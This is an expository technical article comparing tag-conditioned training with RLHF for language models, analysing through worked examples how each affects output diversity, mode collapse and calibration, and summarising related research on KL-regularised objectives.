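# Output diversity and calibration in tag-conditioned and RLHF-tuned language models

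## Two ways to train on preferences, and what diversity and calibration mean

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from them. After its first round of training, it imitates text from the internet, including insults and errors. Developers can then teach it human preferences in two ways. One is to label text by how good it is, train the model to predict the labelled text, and then prompt it with the "good" label. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them roughly as human raters would, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

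The two methods may produce different kinds of system. Suppose we ask a model of each kind to name a cat, repeat the request a hundred times, and count the names. If a model gives "Luna" a probability of 30%, that number might estimate how often "Luna" follows such a request in some body of text, or it might only reflect how hard training pushed the model towards "Luna". We call a model a predictor if its output probabilities estimate what some source of text would produce, and a policy if they are choices shaped by the reward they bring. On one view, a model trained by labelling is still a predictor, but of a narrower range of text, while RLHF turns the model into a policy.

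*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the field's usual definition of a policy, a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Any language model fits this definition, with the prompt as the state and the completion as the action, so calling a model a policy does not settle the dispute, which is about the narrower sense above.

### The base model

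Both methods build on next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of one. As Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) set it out in *CTRL*, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

A network that can predict the next token can also write, because software can draw a token from its predictions, append it to the text, and repeat. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the tokens in a large text collection. A base model has had only this training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the aim of language models as estimating a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

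A base model is also a poor assistant. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then strays to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was tuned with RLHF and other methods, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

The sampling temperature $T$ affects how varied a model's output is. Before sampling, software divides the network's score for each token by $T$, and the token's probability is then proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/T)$. At $T=1$, sampling follows the model's own probabilities. At $T=0.5$, odds of 2 to 1 between two tokens become 4 to 1, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 1. Lowering the temperature can make any model repetitive without training it, so two models need the same temperature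 before their variety can be compared.

### Conditional training

Conditional training adds tags to the training text and leaves the rest of the training method unchanged. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a simple version in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split each document into segments, which were sentences in prose and lines in Python code, and an automatic scorer gave each segment a reward $R$. They put a "good" tag before each segment whose reward reached a threshold $t$ and a "bad" tag before the others. They then trained the model on all the text by ordinary next-token likelihood, with the tags as extra tokens to predict. To generate text from the resulting tag-conditioned model, they gave it the good tag and let it continue.

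This procedure doesn't use the model's own outputs in training, so it never rewards the model for something it wrote. It also keeps the low-scoring documents, which developers would discard if they were filtering. The model learns from these documents what bad text is like, and the prompt then steers it away from writing such text.

This work measured "human preferences" indirectly, using a classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal information and a checker for the Python style guide. The thresholds were strict. For toxicity, the cut-off was a classifier probability of 0.00056, so many sentences that no reader would mind presumably got the bad tag.

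Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1% of sentences untagged so that the training data would include some ordinary text. To generate prose, they put one good tag at the start and then blocked the model from producing either tag. Nearly every sentence in training had its own tag, so from its second sentence on, the model was writing in a format that was rare in its training data. This is a small reason for caution about treating its probabilities as clean estimates.

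Researchers conditioned models on tags before they used the method for preferences. Keskar and colleagues trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with control codes, most of which named the text's source. For product reviews, a further code could specify the rating, which is close to a quality tag. The method also has roots in reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues point to Schmidhuber's "upside-down" reinforcement learning of 2019, which maps desired rewards to actions instead of predicting rewards. They also cite the decision transformer of 2021, a sequence model that learns from records of rewards, states and actions, then picks an action by conditioning on a high reward.

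### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the standard account of RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, into InstructGPT in three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on a small, hand-picked set of examples. The set had about 13,000 prompts, with good answers written by contractors. Ouyang and colleagues went through the examples 16 times because human ratings kept improving, even though the loss on held-out examples, which measures prediction error, was already getting worse after the first pass.

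Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every pair within a ranking counted as one comparison, so nine answers gave 36. A network then learned to attach a number $r(x,y)$ to each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ such that the numbers reproduce the comparisons. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

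When two responses have equal rewards, raters split evenly between them. When one response's reward is one point higher, about 73% of raters prefer it and 27% prefer the other. A modest difference in reward can therefore reflect real disagreement among raters.

In the last stage the model receives a prompt, writes a complete answer and gets the reward for it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the parameters so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

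$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another; here it is the average, over answers that $\pi$ itself writes, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. A large $\beta$ holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward.

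Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also serves to preserve diversity and keep the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

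Real RLHF-tuned models are trained on more than the formula includes. The default version of InstructGPT also had a term for the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, so part of its training during the reinforcement learning stage was still prediction. Lambert describes preference tuning in current practice as one component among several, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with leading models going through many rounds. Comparing a released model with its base therefore measures the combined effect of all this training.

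### What counts as variety

The standard measure of variety is entropy, the average uncertainty of a distribution in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

If a model gives four cat names 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits, the same as two tosses of a fair coin. If one name gets 97% and the other three get 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. All four names are still possible in the second case, but most requests will return the same one.

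Diversity can be measured within a single output, across repeated answers to one prompt, or across answers to different prompts. A model can write fluent, unrepetitive answers that are nearly identical each time someone repeats the prompt. It can also vary its answers to each prompt while giving every prompt the same opening, layout and cheerful last line. A result about one kind of diversity is therefore weak evidence about the others. Korbak and colleagues, for example, checked for repetition using the share of distinct words within a sample, and measured diversity using the entropy of words over 2,048 samples. They drew those samples with no prompt beyond the start marker and, for the tag-conditioned model, the good tag. Such numbers describe the model's output as a whole and don't measure how much it varies on any one question.

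Diversity of wording can also differ from diversity of meaning. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" all give the same answer, but entropy over tokens counts them as variety. A model that settled on one phrasing would have lower entropy without losing anything a reader cares about. Conversely, a hundred stories with the same plot but different words score well on any diversity measure based on word counts.

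### Two senses of calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. "Calibration" has two meanings for language models, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

Calibration to the text means that a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text distribution it is meant to predict. For a base model, that distribution is its training text. For a tag-conditioned model under the good tag, it is the part of the training text with that tag. An RLHF-tuned model has no such collection of text, so we have to work out from the training objective what distribution, if any, it should match.

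A model is calibrated to the truth when the probability it gives an answer matches how often such answers are correct. An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how this differs from calibration to the training text. Suppose half of all people believe a misconception. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its replies. If the training text mirrors what people believe, however, a model calibrated to the text would assert it half the time. The two kinds of calibration agree only where the share of writers who give an answer matches the chance that such an answer is right, so preference training could improve one and worsen the other.

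Nearly all measurements of calibration compare a model's confidence with the truth, because multiple-choice exams make the truth easy to check. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) take the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to one, and treat the largest as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if a fraction $c$ of the answers it gives with confidence $c$ are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To estimate it, experimenters sort the questions into bins by confidence and weight each bin's gap by its share of the questions.

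Suppose a model answers 100 questions, grouped into two bins by its confidence. In the first bin, it is 90% confident on each of 60 questions and gets 45 right, which is 75%, a gap of 15 points. In the second, it is 60% confident on each of 40 questions and gets 26 right, which is 65%, a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the questions: $0.6\times 0.15+0.4\times 0.05=0.11$. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, so the gaps would partly cancel in a signed average, but the calibration error uses their absolute values.

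A low calibration error doesn't show that a model is competent. Xiao and colleagues describe a guesser that assigns 25% probability to each of the four letters on every question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, its calibration error is zero and its accuracy is 25%. Exam results are also weak evidence about free writing, because an exam measures only one distribution over four letters.

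### Narrowing and mode collapse

Any method that works will reduce entropy somewhat, because it removes outputs that people dislike. The important difference is in how the method redistributes their probability. Narrowing is the loss of entropy from excluding badly rated outputs while keeping the relative odds of the rest. Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on a few outputs even though others are rated just as good or nearly as good.

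Suppose a base model names cats as in the first column below, and raters object only to the obscenity.

| Answer | Base model | After narrowing | After mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 40% | 50% | 98% |
| Milo | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| Felix | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| an obscenity | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy | 1.92 bits | 1.50 bits | 0.16 bits |

Both tuned models have stopped swearing, and a rater who saw one answer from each could not tell them apart. In the narrowed model, "Luna" is still twice as likely as "Milo", as it was before tuning. In the collapsed model it is 98 times as likely, although the ratings contained no preference for this change. Only the narrowed model's probabilities can still be read as a forecast of what the original text would contain with the obscenities removed.

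Entropy alone does not distinguish narrowing from collapse. When raters accept only one answer, narrowing reduces the entropy to zero, and this should not be called a collapse. To diagnose a collapse, an experimenter needs the ratings of the outputs that disappeared and their odds in the model before tuning. The diagnosis also depends on what the tuned model is compared with. Xiao and colleagues use the related term "preference collapse" for a model that favours the preferred answer of a pair by a larger margin than human raters do. If raters were evenly divided between "Luna" and "Milo", the narrowed model in the table, at 2 to 1, would meet that definition, even though its odds are the same as the base model's.

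The table also simplifies real ratings, which come in degrees. Raters may like "Luna" slightly better than "Milo", and under RLHF a slightly higher reward is supposed to raise an answer's probability by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

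## What each method would learn if training were perfect

If training were perfect, the training objective would determine how much a higher reward raises an answer's probability. Perfect training would require unlimited data, a network that can represent any distribution, and an optimizer that finds the best one. Real training meets none of these conditions, but the ideal case is still informative because if even perfect training produces a narrow range of answers, better training won't restore the variety.

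For a fixed prompt, let $x$ be a complete answer and $p(x)$ its probability before any preference training. For conditional training, $p(x)$ is the answer's frequency in the training text, and for RLHF it is the answer's probability under the reference model. In practice the two differ because the reference model has normally gone through supervised fine-tuning, but using one symbol for both makes the methods easier to compare.

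### The target of conditional training

Raters disagree, so some copies of an answer may carry the good tag and others the bad one. Let $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ be the share of copies with the good tag. Bayes' rule then gives the frequency of $x$ among all the good-tagged answers:

$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})},\qquad P(\text{good})=\sum_x p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x).$$

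Next-token training leads to this distribution because of how the loss works. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $x$ after the good tag, its average loss on good-tagged text is

$$-\sum_x p(x\mid\text{good})\log q(x)=H_{\text{good}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\text{good})\,\|\,q\big).$$

The first term is the entropy of the good-tagged text, which does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero if $q$ matches the distribution of good-tagged text exactly and positive otherwise, so the model with the lowest loss is $p(x\mid\text{good})$.

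The formula multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of getting a good tag, then rescales the results to sum to 1. When an automatic scorer with a fixed cut-off assigns the tags, as in the pretraining experiments of Korbak, Shi and colleagues, that chance is either 0 or 1. The result is exactly narrowing, because texts that fail get zero probability and texts that pass keep their old odds against each other.

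### The target of RLHF

In this notation the RLHF objective is $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, and the distribution that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\left[\log\pi^*(x)-\log p(x)+\log Z\right]$. Substituting this into the objective makes the $\log p(x)$ terms cancel, leaving

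$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the model to $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ is the only optimal solution. This divergence measures the distance to the target, whereas the KL penalty measures the distance to the starting point.

The formula is older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that statistical physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The formula requires $Z$ to be finite, which is true whenever rewards have an upper limit.

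Subtracting the penalty from an answer's reward gives its net reward, $r(x)-\beta\log(\pi(x)/p(x))$, which falls as the model makes the answer more likely. At the target, every answer has the same net reward, $\beta\log Z$, so shifting probability from one answer to another gains nothing.

Conditional training also minimizes a different divergence from RLHF: forward KL, which puts the target first and the model second, rather than reverse KL, which swaps them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses these standard names for likelihood training and reinforcement learning. Under perfect training the order makes no difference, because both divergences are zero only when the model matches the target. The order can matter a good deal when the model can't match the target.

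### An example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, each with some chance of a good rating. For RLHF, the reward is that chance and $\beta=0.1$.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of a good rating | Conditioned on "good" | RLHF target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.514 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.386 | 0.428 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.0007 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.00005 |
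| Entropy | 1.85 bits | | 1.41 bits | 0.99 bits |

For the conditioned column, the overall chance of a good rating is $0.36+0.27+0.06+0.01=0.70$, so A's share is $0.36/0.70$. The RLHF column's weights are $0.4e^9$, $0.3e^9$, $0.2e^3$ and $0.1e^1$. Dividing them by $e^9$ gives 0.4, 0.3, about 0.0005 and about 0.00003, which sum to about 0.7005.

A and B have equal rewards, so their odds stay at 4 to 3 under both methods. A is twice as likely as C in the base model, 6 times as likely after conditioning, and about 800 times as likely after RLHF. Conditioning multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two chances, $0.9/0.3=3$, while RLHF multiplies them by the exponential of their difference over $\beta$, $e^{0.6/0.1}\approx 403$.

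The RLHF target has much lower entropy because raters dislike C most of the time and D nearly always. This is not mode collapse, since the two answers they like keep their relative odds. A model that had collapsed to always answering A would score 0.808 on the objective, below both the RLHF target (0.864) and the conditioned distribution (0.825), though above the base model (0.700).

Without the KL penalty, any split between A and B earns the maximum expected reward of 0.9, including giving everything to A or everything to B. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves more generally that, for tasks with checkable answers, any distribution over the correct answers is optimal. The proof allows for collapse onto one answer but doesn't show that training must end there. If a single answer has the highest reward, however, the optimum without the penalty puts all the probability on it.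 *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

Even a tiny penalty determines the split between A and B. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches 4/7 for A and 3/7 for B, whereas at exactly zero every split is equally good. If rewards are 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones, then as $\beta$ approaches zero the RLHF target approaches the base model with the invalid answers removed. Conditioning on validity gives the same result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the ideal, but adds that a small $\beta$ can still cause collapse when the network can't represent the filtered model.

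### When the two targets coincide

If the reward is $r(x)=\beta\log P(\text{good}\mid x)$, then $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is just $P(\text{good}\mid x)$, $Z$ is $P(\text{good})$, and the RLHF target becomes

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}=p(x\mid\text{good}).$$

In the example, this would mean rewards of about −0.01 for A and B, −0.12 for C and −0.23 for D. Adding a constant to all four would not change the resulting model, because $Z$ absorbs it. Only the differences between the rewards matter, and the largest is 0.22 here, compared with 0.8 in the table. With these rewards, perfect RLHF and perfect conditional training would give identical models, as long as both started from the same $p(x)$. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the same equivalence for written feedback, with the log-probability of positive feedback as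 the reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley base their interpretation of RLHF on this equivalence. Bayesian inference means updating a prior distribution on evidence to get a posterior. They treat the language model before tuning as the prior, the reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. To make the evidence a probability, they assume that rewards are never positive and define a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for text $x$ with probability $e^{r(x)}$. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the original model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Training with a KL penalty then approximates the posterior.

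On this reading, $\beta$ controls how much evidence the update uses. Suppose $n$ raters judge each answer independently, and we condition on all of them calling it good. The posterior is then proportional to $p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)^n$, which is the RLHF target for a reward of $\log P(\text{good}\mid x)$ and $\beta=1/n$. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 therefore has the same effect as conditioning on ten good ratings instead of one.

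The paper concludes from this that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes a reward. It argues that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty degrades language models, while some methods outside reinforcement learning work well by minimizing a divergence to a target distribution. Its example is generative distributional control, which defines a target distribution and minimizes the forward KL to it. The paper also expresses doubt that reinforcement learning is an adequate framework for tuning language models. It acknowledges that its account doesn't explain why, in some RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and that the account offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

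A perfectly trained RLHF model could have the same output distribution as a perfectly trained tag-conditioned model, so what the two methods would converge to can't support a sharp contrast between tagged predictors and RLHF policies. If two models assign identical probabilities, calling one a predictor and the other a policy makes sense only if the words describe something other than those probabilities, such as how the network computes them.

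But any reward with an upper limit $r_{\max}$ allows this Bayesian reading. The quantity $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1, so we can always call it the probability of some event and say that RLHF conditions on that event. For the RLHF column in the table, the event would have probability 1 for A and B, 0.0025 for C and 0.0003 for D. The target is therefore a posterior, but no event with these probabilities occurred in the ratings, where C got a good rating 30% of the time.

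The equivalence also holds in reverse. Any distribution $q$ that gives zero probability wherever $p$ does is the RLHF target for the reward $\beta\log(q(x)/p(x))$. The formulas alone therefore can't show that RLHF preserves prediction, or that conditional training involves no choice.

The two methods still differ in where their numbers come from. In conditional training, the chance of a good tag is a frequency in the data. A stricter cut-off changes which texts count as good, but a developer can still collect those texts and compare the model's probabilities with them. In RLHF, the developer chooses $\beta$ separately from the ratings, and only particular combinations of reward and $\beta$ reproduce a frequency that anyone could check. Even then, the match holds for the ideal solution, not necessarily for a trained model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the same result,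 calls such limits only suggestive of how models behave in practice.

### When the target itself concentrates

The exponential makes the RLHF target very sensitive to small differences in reward. At $\beta=0.01$, a gap of 0.04 multiplies the odds by $e^4\approx 55$. Suppose B's chance of a good rating drops from 0.9 to 0.86 and everything else stays the same. The RLHF target at this $\beta$ then gives A 98.6% and B 1.4%, with an entropy of about 0.1 bits. Conditioning gives A 52% and B 37.5%, because the same gap multiplies the odds by only $0.9/0.86\approx 1.05$. The exact RLHF solution is therefore mode-collapsed, even though raters like B almost as much as A.

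The same thing happens with rewards that come from comparisons. If 52% of raters prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.08. With $\beta=1$ the odds change by a factor of 1.08, which matches the raters' split. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 2.2, and with $\beta=0.01$ it is about 3,000. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes this as a way for a slight majority among annotators to become a strong preference in the model.

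GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, develop this into a general argument that the RLHF objective itself often has a narrow solution. The paper's first version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), works from the odds between two answers, in which $Z$ cancels:

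$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

When the penalty is weak and the rewards differ, the second term dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues consider $\beta=0.001$, which they call a common setting, and a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely. The better answer ends up $e^{100}$ times as likely, a number with 44 digits. Whether a gap of 0.1 is realistic depends on the scale of the rewards, so $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing that scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving $\beta$.

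In the other case, the rewards are equal, as is standard for mathematics problems where every correct answer scores 1. The second term is then zero, so the odds between correct answers stay as they were in the base model for any value of $\beta$. If one correct answer started out 15 times as likely as another, it stays 15 times as likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Under the definitions used for the cat names, though, it is narrowing. Conditioning on correctness would leave the same lopsided odds, so this case gives no reason to prefer conditional training. The two methods differ only in the amplification of unequal rewards.

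When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer ends up more likely. In one simulation, the answer that started out more likely had a reward of 0.75 and the other had a reward of 1. By the formula, they should be equally likely at $\beta\approx 0.132$, and in the simulation the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Two such answers are therefore equally likely at only one value of $\beta$, and a third answer would generally need a different value.

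*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same target formula that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that collapse is impossible. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be negligible. In the example with B at 0.86, C has a probability of about $4\times10^{-27}$, so it will never appear in practice.

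Researchers also disagree about the role of reverse KL. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes, which they say makes the model concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. This explanation applies when the model fails to match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a target that is already concentrated, so even a perfect match would be narrow. Both explanations could be right.

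Replacing the KL penalty with its forward version doesn't reliably help either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then $\beta p(x)/(\Lambda-r(x))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with B at 0.86 and $\beta=0.01$, this gives A about 93% and B about 7%. That split is less extreme than 98.6% and 1.4%, but still far from matching the raters, who were nearly indifferent.

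### A remedy that changes the reward

If the target is the problem, one solution is to design a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. A developer chooses a threshold for "good", and the algorithm picks as its anchor $z$ the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer $x$ then gets the reward

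$$r(z)+\beta\left[\log p(z)-\log p(x)\right],$$

and the other answers keep their old rewards. The second term compensates an answer for being rare in the reference model. In the original example with $\beta=0.1$, the anchor is A, B's reward rises from 0.9 to about 0.929, and the target gives A and B just under 50% each.

This produces more variety than narrowing does, but it discards the base model's odds of 4 to 3. The 50% for B no longer estimates how often B would appear among well-rated texts, so a model can become more diverse but predict less accurately. Dierking and colleagues propose a related method in which the developer also chooses the frequencies, specifying how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximizes reward while keeping the model close to that distribution. Within each perspective, the answers keep the relative odds that ordinary RLHF would give them.

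GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in three settings. In the simplest, a 3-billion-parameter model had to output 1 or 2 in the right format, and either number earned the full reward. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. Equal rewards should preserve the base model's odds, so the target alone can't explain the collapse unless those odds were already extreme. Any run that settled on 2 must have missed its target, because the target also favours 1.

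The second test, which used open-ended questions and a learned reward model, had more mixed results. MARA scored higher than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on a reward model it hadn't trained against. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88 with one of those algorithms, 4.14 with the reverse KL version of MARA and 4.62 with the forward KL version. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is much bigger than the noise. On a separate measure of diversity in meaning, the two versions of MARA scored 0.186 and 0.193, about the same as the standard algorithm's 0.192 and below the base model's 0.220.

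In the third test, models designed drug-like molecules, and MARA found a somewhat larger number of distinct high-scoring molecules with the same number of reward evaluations. On one task, it averaged 6,834 over five runs, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same, so the additional molecules were probably structurally similar to ones the standard method could already find.

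## Whether a perfectly trained model would stay calibrated

A perfectly trained tag-conditioned model matches the good-tagged text, so it is calibrated to well-rated text, whatever the tags record. It is calibrated to the truth only if, for questions of a given kind, the share of well-rated answers that are "yes" matches the share of questions whose true answer is "yes". Whether these shares match depends on who wrote the answers and how much they knew.

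### A question with an 80% answer

Suppose people ask a model whether certain villages have a railway station. The model has read nothing about these villages, but the question gives their size and region, and 80% of such villages have a station. The best forecast is therefore 80% for "yes", and we assume the base model gives exactly that. The developers then collect answers about other villages of the same kind, check them against a map, tag the correct ones as good and train the model on the resulting data. The figures below are hypothetical and calculated with Bayes' rule.

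If residents wrote the answers, every answer is correct and 80% of them say "yes". The trained model assigns "yes" a probability of 80% for a new village, so it is calibrated to both the text and the truth.

Now suppose the developers sampled the answers from the model itself. It says "yes" 80% of the time whether or not the village has a station. Correct "yes" answers make up $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ of the total and correct "no" answers make up $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, so

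$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.04}\approx 0.94.$$

The new model is still calibrated to its training text, in which 94% of the good answers say "yes". But only 80% of new villages have a station, so it is overconfident by 14 points. Tagging caused this error. When a village has no station, the original model guesses correctly only a fifth of the time, so most of these villages are missing from the samples tagged good. Retraining on all the samples without tags would have left the figure at 80%.

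More generally, let $a$ be the share of answers about villages with a station that are correct, and $b$ the same share for villages without one. Conditioning on correctness gives "yes" a probability of $0.8a/(0.8a+0.2b)$, which is 80% only if $a=b$.

| Who answers | Correct if there is a station | Correct if there is none | "Yes" among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100% | 100% | 80% |
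| Visitors who toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| The model, sampled | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Visitors who always pick the likelier answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Half of the coin-tossers' answers are wrong, but the correct half makes perfectly calibrated training data. Human authorship doesn't guarantee calibration, because people who guess from the same evidence as the model produce the same bias. Real question-and-answer text presumably mixes knowledge with guesses, so conditioning on correctness would make a model somewhat overconfident even if people wrote all of the text.

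The developers could avoid the damage in two simple ways. They could correct the wrong answers instead of discarding them, which would restore the 80%. Or they could keep the wrong answers under the bad tag, as conditional training normally does, and calculate the forecast from both tags. Of all the answers, 64% are a "yes" with the good tag and 16% are a "yes" with the bad tag, so a "yes" is correct in $0.64/0.80=80\%$ of cases. A perfectly trained model that predicts the tags as well as the answers would give both percentages, but a model trained only on the correct answers would not, because it never learned how often "yes" was wrong.

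### Repeating the procedure

Developers can sample from the new model, mark its answers and train again. Each round multiplies the odds of "yes" by $0.8/0.2=4$.

| Rounds of marking and retraining | Probability of "yes" | Sampled answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

The last column shows why a developer might keep training. Someone who must answer "yes" or "no" is right most often by always saying "yes", so every round improves accuracy while making the probabilities worse as forecasts. The model would be calibrated only if the developer stopped at the right moment. For example, a model that started at 50% would be calibrated after exactly one round and overconfident after the second.

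Perfect RLHF has a similar effect, because another round of marking acts like another good rating, which in turn acts like a lower $\beta$. Suppose a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The RLHF target then gives "yes" 88% at $\beta=1$ and 99.9% at $\beta=0.1$. Any finite $\beta$ moves the model towards the likelier answer, so no strength of KL penalty keeps it at 80%.

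*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also warns that such near-certain answers tend to stay the same when a question changes slightly, although the correct answer may change completely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some evidence that confidence can rise regardless of correctness. In one of its experiments, reinforcement learning raised the average probability of a model's incorrect answers as well as its correct ones.

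Training on a model's own answers doesn't have to end in certainty, though, if the reward is different. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model that samples 32 answers to each question and receives a reward for each one equal to its correctness minus the probability the model gave it. For the villages, if the model says "yes" with probability $p$, the average reward is $0.8-p$ for a "yes" and $0.2-(1-p)$ for a "no". "Yes" has the higher average reward when $p$ is below 80%, so training raises $p$, and the reverse happens above 80%. At exactly 80%, both average rewards are zero and training doesn't push $p$ in either direction on average, so by this arithmetic the procedure should settle on the calibrated forecast.

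Training in *SanSi* treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number when computing each update. If it instead maximized the average reward directly, including the effect of $p$ on the subtraction, the optimum would be 65%.

The published work closest to the repeated example is on generative models that train on selected samples of their own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) summarizes the central result of an earlier paper by Ferbach and colleagues, which is that repeated selection implicitly optimizes a fixed preference and can amplify bias, while real data has a stabilizing effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the drift in experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. An image model repeatedly retrained on samples selected by preference produced more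 and more airplanes, the most preferred class.

These results concern preferences rather than factual questions, so they support the direction of the drift but not the percentages. Real data also stabilizes the model in the village example. If residents write half of the good-tagged answers in every round and the rest are the model's marked samples, the probability of "yes" settles at about 88% instead of reaching 100%. If residents write only a tenth, it settles at about 97%.

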